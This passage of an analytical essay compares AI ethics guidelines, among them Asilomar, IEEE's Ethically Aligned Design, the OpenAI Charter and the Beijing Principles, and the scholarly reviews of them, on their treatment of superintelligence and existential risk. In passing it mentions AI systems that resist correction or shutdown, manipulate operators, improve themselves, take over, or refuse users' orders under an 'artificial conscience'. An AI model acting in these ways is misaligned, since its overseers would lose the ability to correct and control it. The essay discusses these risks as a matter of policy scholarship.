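In its place, he distinguishes unjustified omissions, such as the hidden social and environmental costs of AI, from justifiable ones. He considers it justifiable to omit AGI and machine consciousness because they are "purely speculative". He concedes that significant parts of the AI community think AGI and its dangers are likely, and suggests that guidelines could discuss them as possible grounds for prohibiting some research.

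This corrected only part of the error. Hagendorff still attributes the absence of AGI from the guidelines to their writers' background in computer science. He also describes machine consciousness as "also omitted from all examined ethical guidelines", where "also" implies that all of them omit AGI too. His table still includes the OpenAI Charter. The new wording fits the Asilomar list slightly better, since the list refers to "superintelligence" and not to "AGI", but a guideline on superintelligence still addresses the subject.

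The article does not explain why the sentence disappeared. Corrêa's group cites him for the milder point that such risks get little discussion, and that point is accurate.

### Larger automated comparisons

*Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) applied text analysis to 436 documents, far more than anyone had coded by hand. The team, from the French engineering school Télécom Paris, started with 730 documents cited in earlier comparisons or lists and kept those that were freely accessible, in English, in their final form and about how AI ought to be. Their collection includes 20 of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines and all six documents behind the five-principle framework, so it must include the Asilomar principles.

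One of their four themes was AGI, with the keywords "agi" and "artificial general intelligence". It appears in 7% of the documents, or about 30, compared with 48% for fairness and 51% for regulation. Most of the documents that mention AGI also mention fairness, so few can be only about the distant future.

The Asilomar list does not count towards the 7% because its principles contain neither keyword. Adding the keyword "superintelligence", as Zeng's group did in 2018, would have been enough to include it. The figure is therefore a good estimate of how many documents use the term AGI, but it is too low for how many discuss AI of that kind.

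Gornet and colleagues then looked more closely at the documents that mention AGI. In one analysis, they divided these texts into short segments and grouped words that tended to appear in the same segments. The group of technical words they had found in the full collection disappeared, and the group of regulatory words shrank. The remaining vocabulary was about standards, moral questions and health. They concluded that AGI was not a topic of technical interest.

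Their second analysis led to a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with the first. They drew a network of phrases that tended to occur in the same texts, and found that the groups of phrases kept their original proportions in the AGI documents. They inferred that all kinds of organisations use the term. With only about 30 documents, a few long ones could have swayed either result. The team also selected whole documents rather than passages about AGI, so a long report on medical AI that mentioned AGI once would have contributed all its medical vocabulary. This may be why health appeared.

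A topic model doesn't need keywords because it finds groups of words that often occur together. A person then decides what each group is about. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) applies this approach to European policies, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) to supranational governance documents. Both describe an early study that used a topic model to group 12 national AI strategies by their priorities. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* also reports that more researchers now combine topic models with manual reading.

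A topic model can find a theme that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but only if the theme is common enough. Hagendorff's 21 guidelines contain about 307,000 words. Asilomar principles 21 to 23 account for 78 of them, roughly one word in 4,000, so a topic model would be unlikely to form a topic around them. Gornet and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods missed the theme of power struggles because it was not common enough in the collection.

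### Coding by language models

Since 2025, researchers have used large language models in a way that is closer to hand coding. They give the model a document and a list of subjects, and it judges how well the document covers each one. The model can recognise a subject described in unfamiliar words, such as the "highly autonomous AI systems" of Asilomar principle 10. But researchers still supply the list, so they can leave a subject out, as happened with Hagendorff's table.

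Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, tried this on more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. Its owner, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collaborated on the pilot. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. Six documents is a small sample for testing a method meant for about a thousand.

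By March 2026 the project covered more than 1,000 documents, most of them American. A voluntary list from a think tank falls outside AGORA's stated scope, so the results do not bear directly on the Asilomar principles. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, reports that the documents most often cover security, governance failures, robustness, privacy and transparency. They least often cover AI welfare and rights, risks from interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. The centralisation of power is close to the worry in principle 23 that superintelligence might benefit only "one state or organization".

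These rankings need some caution because the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tended to overestimate coverage in documents that contained language about governance. The high ranking of "governance failure" is therefore suspect, since nearly every document in the archive is about governance. The initiative was also still systematically checking the classifications.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the same classifications to grade how well 684 US federal documents cover 24 kinds of risk. A document gets the lowest of three grades for a risk it does not mention. A brief mention with no specific measures counts as "minimal" coverage, and "good" coverage requires clear measures or procedures, usually in at least a paragraph.

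They report breadth and depth separately. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that reach the top grade. If 100 of the 684 documents mentioned a risk and 20 of them covered it well, its breadth would be about 15% and its depth 20%. Readers can use these two figures to tell full discussion from passing mentions, which they could not do with the average scores of Schiff's group. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it well, so counting mentions alone would overstate how well the documents cover these risks.

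On this scale, Asilomar principle 21 would probably count as minimal coverage of existential risk, because it names the risk and calls for planning and mitigation but sets out no procedure. Under the rules of Schiff's group, the same sentence could receive the highest score. A middle grade would have suited Hagendorff's purpose better than a yes or no, since it would have let him record that the Asilomar list mentions existential risk without explaining it.

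## Which other guideline sets address superintelligence or existential risk

Zeng's group and Schiff's group both found few guideline sets that dealt with AGI or existential risk, and Hagendorff at first thought his sample had none. Calling the Asilomar list distinctive could mean that it was the first to raise these subjects, the only one to do so, or the one with the most demanding recommendations. Counting the documents that mention a subject can't separate these claims, because the count doesn't show which document came first or what each one recommended.

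A better test is whether each text itself mentions AGI or superintelligence, mentions human extinction or existential risk, and recommends a specific measure. A text may do only some of these. In 2018, OpenAI wrote at length about AGI without mentioning extinction. In 2016, the US government raised extinction but recommended doing very little about it.

### What the US government and the IEEE published before Asilomar

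The Obama administration released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, more than three months before the Asilomar Principles appeared. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quotes the report's conclusion that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

*White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of AI that surpasses people, reproduces passages from the government report. The committee behind that report described how recursive self-improvement might carry machines far beyond human intelligence. If such machines controlled enough critical systems, humans might be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The committee wrote this before the Asilomar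 meeting.

The committee gave two reasons for setting the worry aside. First, experts in the private sector agreed that "General AI", another name for AGI, was at least decades away. This forecast is about timing rather than an upper limit, so it doesn't conflict with principle 19. Second, the committee argued that the right policies in the near to medium term are almost the same whether or not the fears are justified. For example, a government should pay for research on secure systems whether it fears runaway machines or only hacked hospital software.

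This works for generally useful research, but less well for a measure that is useful only if the fear is justified, such as an inspectorate for self-improving systems. The committee left open the possibility of changing its mind. It wanted investment in research on longer-term capabilities and discussed ways to monitor progress, including repeated surveys of experts and forecasting tournaments, which reward accurate predictions. Researchers had suggested milestones that would show General AI was approaching, such as a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person.

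MIRI called the result "very promising". Schiff's group later cited a 2016 report from the president's office, almost certainly this one, as an example of downplaying the subject. Both reactions make sense, because an official mention of extinction by AI was notable in 2016, regardless of what the officials concluded.

The disagreement had already appeared in the public consultation before the report. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The Future of Humanity Institute, led by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, instead proposed four research topics, including how to build systems that have no incentive to resist interruption.

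IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a draft released for public comment on 13 December 2016, covers the subject in much more depth, with a seven-page chapter on the safety of AGI and artificial superintelligence. The chapter predicts that future AI will matter on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It warns that small defects in a very capable system could have very large effects and that safety would be hard to add afterwards. It compares this to the programming language C, whose designers chose a memory-saving way to mark the end of a piece of text that attackers still exploit.

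The IEEE committee ends the chapter by quoting the "common good principle" from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and urging developers to adopt it. Asilomar principle 23, "Common Good", has the same name and almost the same content. Under both versions, superintelligence must serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit "all humanity". The Asilomar drafters reversed the order of these conditions and added "rather than one state or organization".

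The borrowing fits the Asilomar organisers' aim of collecting published views and looking for overlap. The core of principle 23 was already more than two years old when they adopted it.

The IEEE committee also gave more practical advice on dangerous systems than the Asilomar drafters did. It recommended that organisations building very capable AI set up review boards of impartial experts and decide in advance which events would trigger a special review. Its examples were a system dramatically outperforming expectations, performing "rapid self-improvement", or failing at corrigibility, which means resisting its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. The committee also wanted systems to be "safe by design". A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators does not meet this standard if only a technical restriction stops it from doing so, even if the restriction always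 holds.

The chapter does not mention extinction. The committee wrote vaguely of "unanticipated or unintended behavior" and of a transformation that might not be positive.

The four general principles at the front of the draft cover human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness, but none of this material. The second version still includes the chapter on AGI and superintelligence, according to the outline by Explore AI Ethics (2017), and Floridi and Cowls took five principles from that version for their framework. So besides Asilomar, one of their six sources had a chapter on superintelligence, separate from its principles.

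### AGI and superintelligence in the texts of 2018 and 2019

OpenAI made the most concrete promise of the period in its 2018 Charter. The company defines AGI there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and worries that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety. It promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building AGI first, if that project shares its concern for human values and safety. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

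Asilomar principle 5 calls on rival teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. The OpenAI Charter states roughly when OpenAI would stop competing with a rival and start helping it. It leaves much to OpenAI's judgement, including whether the rival is careful enough to deserve help, and defers the details to "case-by-case agreements". The Charter mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, although people who worry about either think that machines able to outperform humans at most paid work are well on the way from one to the other.

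Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's commitments in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) but left out the pledge to stop and assist. Altman expects periods when the company will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Unlike the old pledge, this covers problems that arise while OpenAI is ahead, but it is vaguer because it doesn't specify a trigger. The language about danger is more explicit than before. Altman warns that a few companies might control superintelligence and refers to "catastrophic harm".

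The European Commission's expert group disagreed about whether the subject deserved concern. Its draft guidelines of December 2018 included a passage on longer-term concerns, such as artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI. The group noted that the passage had been highly controversial among its members and asked the public for views. The final guidelines, published in April 2019, kept a shorter passage that recommends assessing long-term concerns regularly, because their impact could be high and nobody knows how the technology will develop. The final version moved AGI and superintelligence to a footnote, with the remark that many people consider them unrealistic. It also dropped the reference to self-improvement, which was the closest match to principle 22.

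The idea that uncertain risks deserve attention if they would be large enough survived, and it closely resembles the reasoning of principle 21. But the expert group's conclusion was weaker, because regularly assessing a risk does not commit anyone to reducing it.

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, released a month later, address AGI and superintelligence in the main text. Under "Long-term Planning", the document states that continuous research on the potential risks of both "should be encouraged". It also calls for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. Leading universities, including Tsinghua and Peking, endorsed the principles on the day of their release. Because the list also covers fairness, privacy, consent and employment, it is the most similar in form to the Asilomar list. However, it does not mention extinction, and it calls for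 research into the risks rather than the mitigation and strict controls that the Asilomar Principles call for.

Dubai had taken up the same subject in January 2019 in more general terms. Smart Dubai (2019), the city's technology office, hoped that its toolkit would evolve into a universal framework. *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, published by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists among the toolkit's principles having a plan for a future in which AI systems "become increasingly intelligent" and not allowing them to "autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans". The UAE government's own summary mentions alignment with human values "in both the long and short term". A keyword search for "superintelligence" would miss all of these phrases, although anyone seriously planning for increasingly intelligent AI would soon reach the subject.

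### Caution without superintelligence

Some documents urge caution about AI without discussing machines that surpass people. The clearest case is Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which does not mention AGI, superintelligence or existential risk. It has ten principles, up from the seven that Floridi and Cowls compared, and each comes with a list of more detailed rules.

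The eighth principle of the Montréal Declaration, on prudence, requires everyone involved in developing AI to anticipate harmful consequences "as far as possible" and take steps to avoid them. AI systems must pass strict tests of reliability and security before they go on the market, and the tests must not endanger people. Organisations should share worldwide any errors and flaws they discover. Another principle requires that any decision to kill be made by a human being.

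The declaration comes closest to addressing extinction in its glossary, which defines sustainable development as meeting current needs "without compromising the existence of future generations". This definition is evidently about the environment, since the principle it explains concerns energy, electronic waste and biodiversity. Read literally, though, the definition would rule out any project that risked human extinction.

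One of the prudence rules contrasts with principle 21. It recommends restricting public access to an algorithm when its misuse would endanger public health or safety "and has a high probability of occurrence". This condition excludes unlikely disasters, however large.

The OECD's 2019 principles and UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* are the most widely endorsed texts of the period, and neither has a principle on AGI, superintelligence or extinction. The OECD asks for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, with continuous risk management. UNESCO asks people not to hand life-and-death decisions to AI. In one passage, it also warns that AI might in the long term challenge people's sense of what is special about human experience and agency, but this concern is about how people see themselves rather than whether they survive.

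The UAE government's *AI Ethics* (2022) shows that wording like Asilomar's can be used without the original concern about existential risk. It calls for "active cooperation" to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", as principle 5 does, and for nations to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, as principle 18 does. Principle 20 recommends "commensurate care and resources" for AI that could change the history of life on Earth, whereas the UAE text recommends "commensurate care" for systems that may significantly affect people's lives, which would include a program that sets insurance premiums.

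None of the eight headline principles in that document concerns increasingly intelligent AI, which had its own principle in Dubai. The document's definition of AI, consistent with an international standard, lists "reasoning, learning and self-improvement" together, treating self-improvement as an ordinary feature of intelligence.

### Public and official statements since 2023

After the release of ChatGPT, governments began to write about the most capable AI systems. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on "frontier AI". Its central demand was that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, through testing, evaluations and other measures (The National, 2023). The signatories were mainly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation, along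 with bias and privacy.

The declaration also warns of possible catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintended. It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, and didn't need to, because "frontier AI" refers to the most capable systems of the day, whatever they can do. Countries could agree on the term without agreeing on how capable AI would become. In that respect it serves the purpose of principle 19 better than "superintelligence" does.

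In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its letter has more than 31,000 signatures, about five times as many as the Asilomar list. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* went further, calling for a prohibition with conditions attached, and its preamble mentions possible human extinction.

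Combs (2025), in *Prince Harry, Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon sign petition*, reported that the petition's supporters included a British prince, a co-founder of Apple, a conservative activist and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Combs described the petition as a call to ban the "reckless development" of superintelligence, but its demand is broader and would also prohibit careful development.

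The *Statement* is stricter than principle 23 and also addresses different concerns. Principle 23 concerns who benefits from superintelligence, while the *Statement* concerns how safe it is and who has agreed to it. If an international laboratory planned to share superintelligence with everyone but could not show that the system was safe, its plan would be acceptable under principle 23 but prohibited under the *Statement*. A company with a design proven safe and enthusiastic public support could meet both of the *Statement*'s conditions and still violate principle 23 by keeping the benefits for its shareholders.

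### The texts side by side

| Text | AGI or superintelligence | Extinction or existential risk | What the authors asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | Both | Extinction, raised and set aside | Research and monitoring |
| IEEE draft, December 2016 | Both | Not in the chapter on AGI | Review boards, with self-improvement as a trigger |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Superintelligence | Existential risks | Mitigation in proportion to expected impact; strict controls on self-improving systems |
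| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | AGI | No | Stop competing and assist a safer project |
| Montréal Declaration, 2018 | No | No | Testing before sale; restricted access to dangerous algorithms |
| EU expert group, draft, December 2018 | AGI | Long-term risks in general | Public comments; more research into the uncertainty |
| Dubai's principles, 2019, in ITU's summary | "Increasingly intelligent" systems | No | A plan for such systems |
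| EU expert group, final text, April 2019 | Both, in a footnote | Long-term risks in general | Regular assessment |
| *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, May 2019 | Both | No | Continuous research on risks |
| OECD principles, 2019 | No | No | Continuous risk management |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | No | No | Human responsibility for life-and-death decisions |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Catastrophic harm only | Safety testing and evaluations |
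| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Superintelligence | Extinction, in the preamble | Prohibition until two conditions are met |
| OpenAI's principles, 2026 | Both | Catastrophic harm only | Cooperation on safety before proceeding further |

Most of the table's rows are documents that could already be expected to deal with advanced AI, so the table does not show how common these subjects were. A random sample would have many more rows marked "no". Gornet's group found the term AGI in 7% of documents, which is a much better guide to how common the subjects were.

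### First, alone or furthest

The Asilomar AI Principles are the earliest text in the table to name existential risk and call for reducing it, but two earlier texts had already discussed superintelligence. The White House report of October 2016 covered superintelligence, self-improvement and extinction, but concluded that extinction should hardly affect policy. The IEEE draft of that December had a chapter on superintelligence and called for plenty of safety work without mentioning extinction.

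Asilomar was not the first guideline set to address superintelligence or existential risk if guideline sets are defined as broadly as in the comparative studies. Hagendorff's table includes a 2016 White House report, and several reviews include a version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. Asilomar could still be the first under a narrower definition that excludes policy reports, such as the White House document, and long consultation documents, such as the IEEE draft.

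The Asilomar Principles were not the only early text to address superintelligence or AGI. American officials, engineers, a company, a European expert group and Chinese scientists all wrote about one or both between 2016 and 2019. Among these other texts, only the White House report mentions extinction, and the committee behind it raised the subject to recommend other priorities. It is therefore fair to call the Asilomar list the only one of these early texts that treats existential risk as something to act on.

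The third claim, that Asilomar went furthest, is true of the danger its drafters named, which was the gravest that anyone took seriously in the early period, but not of what they demanded. OpenAI promised to stop competing under stated conditions, and the IEEE committee described who should review a dangerous project and when. Asilomar's Principles 21 and 22 require planning, mitigation and control, but don't specify who must act or by when.

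Most of the 23 Asilomar principles use "should". Only three use the stronger "must": principle 13, on liberty and personal data, and principles 21 and 22, which are two of the longer-term principles. The Beijing drafters, by comparison, wrote that research on longer-term risks "should be encouraged".

By 2025, the claim no longer held on either measure. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised that year by the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the Asilomar conference, cites human extinction as a risk and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

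### What was particular to the Asilomar list

The Asilomar Principles were unusual in listing existential risk a few lines below privacy and shared prosperity, in a document short enough to read in three minutes. Anyone who signed them for the sake of privacy also endorsed planning for existential risk. The IEEE draft gives superintelligence its own chapter, which a reader interested in personal data could skip. OpenAI's Charter is almost wholly about AGI and does not cover privacy or judicial decisions. The Beijing list came close to the Asilomar combination in 2019 but did not mention extinction.

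Principle 21 also has a rule for deciding how much effort a risk deserves, and none of the other texts in the table has quite the same one. A comparison with the Montréal rule on access to algorithms shows what difference it makes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone will misuse one algorithm and injure 1,000 people, and a one in 10,000 chance that another system will kill all eight billion people on Earth. The expected tolls are:

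0.6 × 1,000 = 600 people injured

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 people killed

Under the Montréal rule, only the algorithm with the 60% chance of misuse qualifies for restriction, because the other harm is improbable. If "expected impact" in Asilomar principle 21 means probability multiplied by severity, the improbable disaster deserves far more effort than the likely misuse.

The weakness of the Asilomar rule is that nobody can measure the one-in-10,000 figure. If the true figure were one in ten million, the expected toll would be 800, and the two risks would look much more alike. The Montréal Declaration is probably at odds with this kind of estimate. Its preamble describes AI's first danger as the illusion that people "can master the future through calculations", a warning about algorithmic government that also applies here. However, a threshold of high probability also requires guessing,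 because someone has to guess which risks fall below it and therefore get no weight.

The demand for strict controls on self-improving systems was the least original of the three features, since the IEEE committee had singled out rapid self-improvement a few weeks earlier. Under the IEEE recommendation, self-improvement during a project triggers a special review, and the reviewers may find no problem. Principle 22 applies to systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth, so the controls should be in place before the system does either. The IEEE committee did not list copying among its triggers. A system that improved itself without being designed to would trigger the IEEE review but would not be covered by the wording of principle 22.

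## Why the comparisons left long-term risk out, and whether they should have

Few guideline sets written before 2020 dealt with AGI or existential risk, so a low count of those that did would have been accurate, but most comparisons gave no count at all. No single explanation fits every study. Their methods may have hidden the subject, their authors may have thought it fanciful, or the scholars who compared guidelines may have worked separately from those who studied extreme risks.

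### Counting and the categories from medicine

Counting favours themes that many documents share. Corrêa's group, for example, added a category only for a principle that appeared more than ten times. But rarity does not explain why Hagendorff's table in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* has no row for AGI and superintelligence. The table has rows for the hidden social and environmental costs of AI, which one guideline discussed, and for the protection of whistleblowers, which two discussed. A row for AGI and superintelligence would have had at least four marks, for the Asilomar list, the OpenAI Charter, the Beijing principles and the IEEE's 2016 draft.

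The categories borrowed from medical ethics explain more of the omission, at least for the five-principle framework and the review of 84 documents. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, notes that the risks in medical ethics mostly come from treating, or failing to treat, somebody's body. A machine that escapes everyone's control doesn't fit that model well, since nobody is obviously in the doctor's position and no particular person is in the patient's. Still, the categories had room for long-term risk, because extinction is a harm, and Floridi and colleagues put recursive self-improvement under non-maleficence in 2018.

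There may be a deeper mismatch between medical ethics and long-term AI risk. As Mittelstadt describes it, doctors refined their principles over centuries, often after terrible failures. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to an American law on research in 1974 and the Belmont Report in 1978. Scholars who apply medicine's principles to AI are borrowing from a profession that could learn from its disasters, but nobody could revise a code of ethics after human extinction.

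### What Floridi and Hagendorff thought of superintelligence

Floridi had made up his mind about superintelligence before he worked on the framework. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, published in spring 2015, he mocked two "churches" and argued that both were wrong. The Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that the present generation has a primary duty to prevent this or make the superintelligence benign. The AItheists believe that computers can never think, so there is nothing to discuss. In Floridi's view, true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible", because nobody knows how to begin building it, and the real danger is people's misuse of ordinary technology.

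Floridi was right to distrust some forecasts. Google's chairman had said in 2013 that many people in AI expected that within five years a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. Floridi bet that no program would win the gold medal in a well-known version of the test by July 2018, and none did.

Floridi's argument from growth curves is less convincing. He argues that growth which looks exponential often follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. He illustrates this with a joke from *The Economist*, which calculated that turkeys, having more than doubled in weight since 1929, would dwarf the planet within 6,000 years. He is right about such curves, but they don't show where AI will level off, and it could be far above human ability. Asilomar principle 19 is a caution against strong assumptions about that limit.

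Someone could also sign the Asilomar list without holding any of the three beliefs that Floridi attacked. Principle 19 contains no forecast, principle 21 is that effort should be proportionate to expected impact, and principle 23 sets conditions for superintelligence without predicting it. Floridi even accepts the claim behind such rules, that if a superintelligence appeared "we would be in deep trouble", but he thinks planning for one is as pointless as planning for the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He therefore disagrees with the list almost entirely about probability.

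Part of the reason may be how the word "intelligence" is understood. Floridi argues that machines "outperform us in ever more tasks, despite being no cleverer than a toaster", much as a dishwasher washes dishes without thinking about them. This is a fair warning against treating performance as proof of a mind. But it gives little reason to think we can control such machines, because a system that outperforms people at planning, persuasion and programming could be dangerous without understanding anything.

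Floridi has hardly changed his position since. His essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* compares worried people to someone who enters a dark room and panics about monsters instead of turning on the light. His later article *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* calls such scenarios "at best distracting and at worst irresponsible". In November 2026 he named control, data and environmental impact as the real fears, according to Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026). An interview in Combate Racismo Ambiental, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), takes its title from his description of the AI apocalypse theory as a mixture of disinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed.

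These views probably help explain why the framework did so little with the longer-term principles. They can't be the whole explanation, since the 2018 article had twelve other authors and every version of the framework at least named recursive self-improvement. There is no such evidence for the review of 84 documents, because Jobin and colleagues gave no opinion on superintelligence in it.

In 2019 Hagendorff wrote, crediting the law professor Ryan Calo, that fear of superintelligence was more common among people without technical experience in AI, such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, while "real" experts generally regarded strong AI (roughly AGI) as "rather absurd". He also suggested that guidelines omitted the subject because computer scientists rather than philosophers had written most of them.

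Some documents in his own sample don't fit that explanation. OpenAI, which employs many computer scientists, wrote a charter about AGI, whereas the AI4People article, whose first author is a philosopher, has only a few words on the subject. The Asilomar list also came from within the field. Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, report that more than 1,000 scientists working directly on AI signed it within six weeks. Some of them, like Dan Weld, had doubts about the longer-term principles, so a signature is weak evidence that a scientist feared long-term risk, but better evidence that they didn't find the subject absurd.

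Hagendorff cited a survey of expert opinion by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in the same paragraph as his remark. Bartosch and colleagues summarise its median dates for strong AI as 2022 on optimistic assumptions, 2040 on realistic ones and 2075 on pessimistic ones. Some of those surveyed had attended conferences on AGI, so the sample was hardly neutral, but the dates suggest that respondents did not consider strong AI absurd.

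By November 2026 the remark was untenable. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at a lecture event in Toronto. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

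Three people are too few to count as a survey. Floridi also wrote in 2015 that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with "abundant financial reasons" to say yes. This is a good reason to discount Legg's forecast somewhat, since Google owns DeepMind, but a poor reason to dismiss Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has been warning people about the technology he helped to invent.

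### Separate groups of researchers

The division between people who study AI's present harms and people who study its extreme risks is older than most of the comparisons. Simeone (2022) quotes a 2017 article in the Italian edition of *Wired* that put Bostrom in one camp and Floridi in the other. Seth Baum called the two sides presentists and futurists in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018).

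If the division explains the omission, scholars who had studied present harms should have been more likely to overlook long-term risk. That fits the review of 84 documents fairly well. The review came from a health ethics laboratory, and its table of themes included surveillance, discrimination and an arms race but not loss of control. Zeng's team, by contrast, worked in an institute for AI research and made AGI one of its ten topics. The explanation fails for Hagendorff, who cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and so knew what people concerned with long-term risk were writing.

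Bartosch and colleagues offer a simpler reason why organisations ignored long-term risk. The dangers of strong AI were "abstract, invisible and largely unknown" and seemed too distant for politics, and most people knew them only from science fiction. This explains the omission in the guidelines better than the omission in the comparisons, because scholars comparing guidelines had a document in front of them that discussed superintelligence.

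### Close readings of the Asilomar list

Few scholars examined the Asilomar list on its own. Paula Boddington discussed it in her 2017 book *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute funded. Hagendorff left the book out of his sample because it "merely repeats" the principles. Garbowski published a critical analysis of the list in 2018.

That remark is hard to reconcile with Hagendorff's use of the book. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* lists it among "meta-studies about AI ethics", and later cites page 56 for the point that companies use ethics mainly for public relations. The Asilomar list makes no such point, and its 23 short principles would not fill 56 pages, so the book must contain more than the list. Hagendorff may have meant only that the book contained no new guidelines. That would be a sound reason to exclude it, since counting the same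 principles twice would distort the table, but "merely repeats" is unfair to the rest of the book.

Bartosch and colleagues went through nearly the whole list for the Federation of German Scientists, which grew out of a 1957 protest by physicists against nuclear armament. They agreed that strong AI was a threat to humanity and welcomed the principles as a start. Their complaint was that the longer-term principles were too weak:

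| Principle | Objection | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Capability Caution | If nobody knows what AI will become, states should agree on red lines in advance | The principle is about beliefs and is compatible with red lines |
| 20 Importance | It never asks whether people may accept such a profound change at all | Planning could include a decision to refuse, though the word "managed" suggests otherwise |
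| 21 Risks | Efforts in proportion to a risk can still fail | No rule guarantees success, but a ban might leave less to chance |
| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | Work on strong AI may continue under strict controls, and the drafters did not consider a ban | The critics concede that someone might ignore a ban |
| 23 Common Good | Why allow superintelligence, and which ideals should it serve? | The principle doesn't require anyone to build it, but it leaves the ideals undefined |

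Bartosch and colleagues also criticised the vote at Asilomar. A principle needed the support of 90% of participants, so just over a tenth of them could block a safeguard. They argued that developing the technology should need 90% support instead, so that just over a tenth could block development. They based this on the precautionary principle in EU law, which calls for protection even before a danger is certain. The rule would be drastic for low-risk software, but it makes sense for a machine that might end humanity.

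Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They call the principles "a harmful diversion" that strengthens industry's control of AI policy and promotes longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority. They compare the 2017 meeting with a 1975 conference at Asilomar, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. The biologists discussed laboratory hazards they understood, while the AI conference, according to Blue and Hogan, turned to speculative dangers when AI's existing harms were already well documented. They add that leading critics of those harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent from the 2017 meeting.

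The criticism of the guest list is strong, because a few invited experts are poorly placed to define what benefits "all humanity". "Diversion" is less persuasive as a description of the text, because 18 of the 23 principles are outside the longer-term group, including those on privacy, explanations in court and shared prosperity. But Blue and Hogan are right that some documented harms are missing. The principles never mention racial or sexual discrimination, or AI's harm to the environment.

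Lekka-Kowalik (2021), in *Morality in the AI World*, reads the principles as demands that only a machine capable of moral judgement could meet. She proposes giving AI an "artificial conscience". But a machine with a conscience might refuse its users' orders, which would be hard to reconcile with principle 16 on human control.

### The case for leaving the subject out

Guideline writers had respectable reasons to avoid superintelligence, one of which is that the subject is speculative. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) separates observable risks, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. It says the idea of an intelligence explosion has gone sixty years "without empirical validation".

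That record is weaker evidence than it seems. The mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed the idea in the 1960s, was writing about a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Nobody has built such a machine, so the record can't show what would happen if someone did. The paper's evidence also ends in 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

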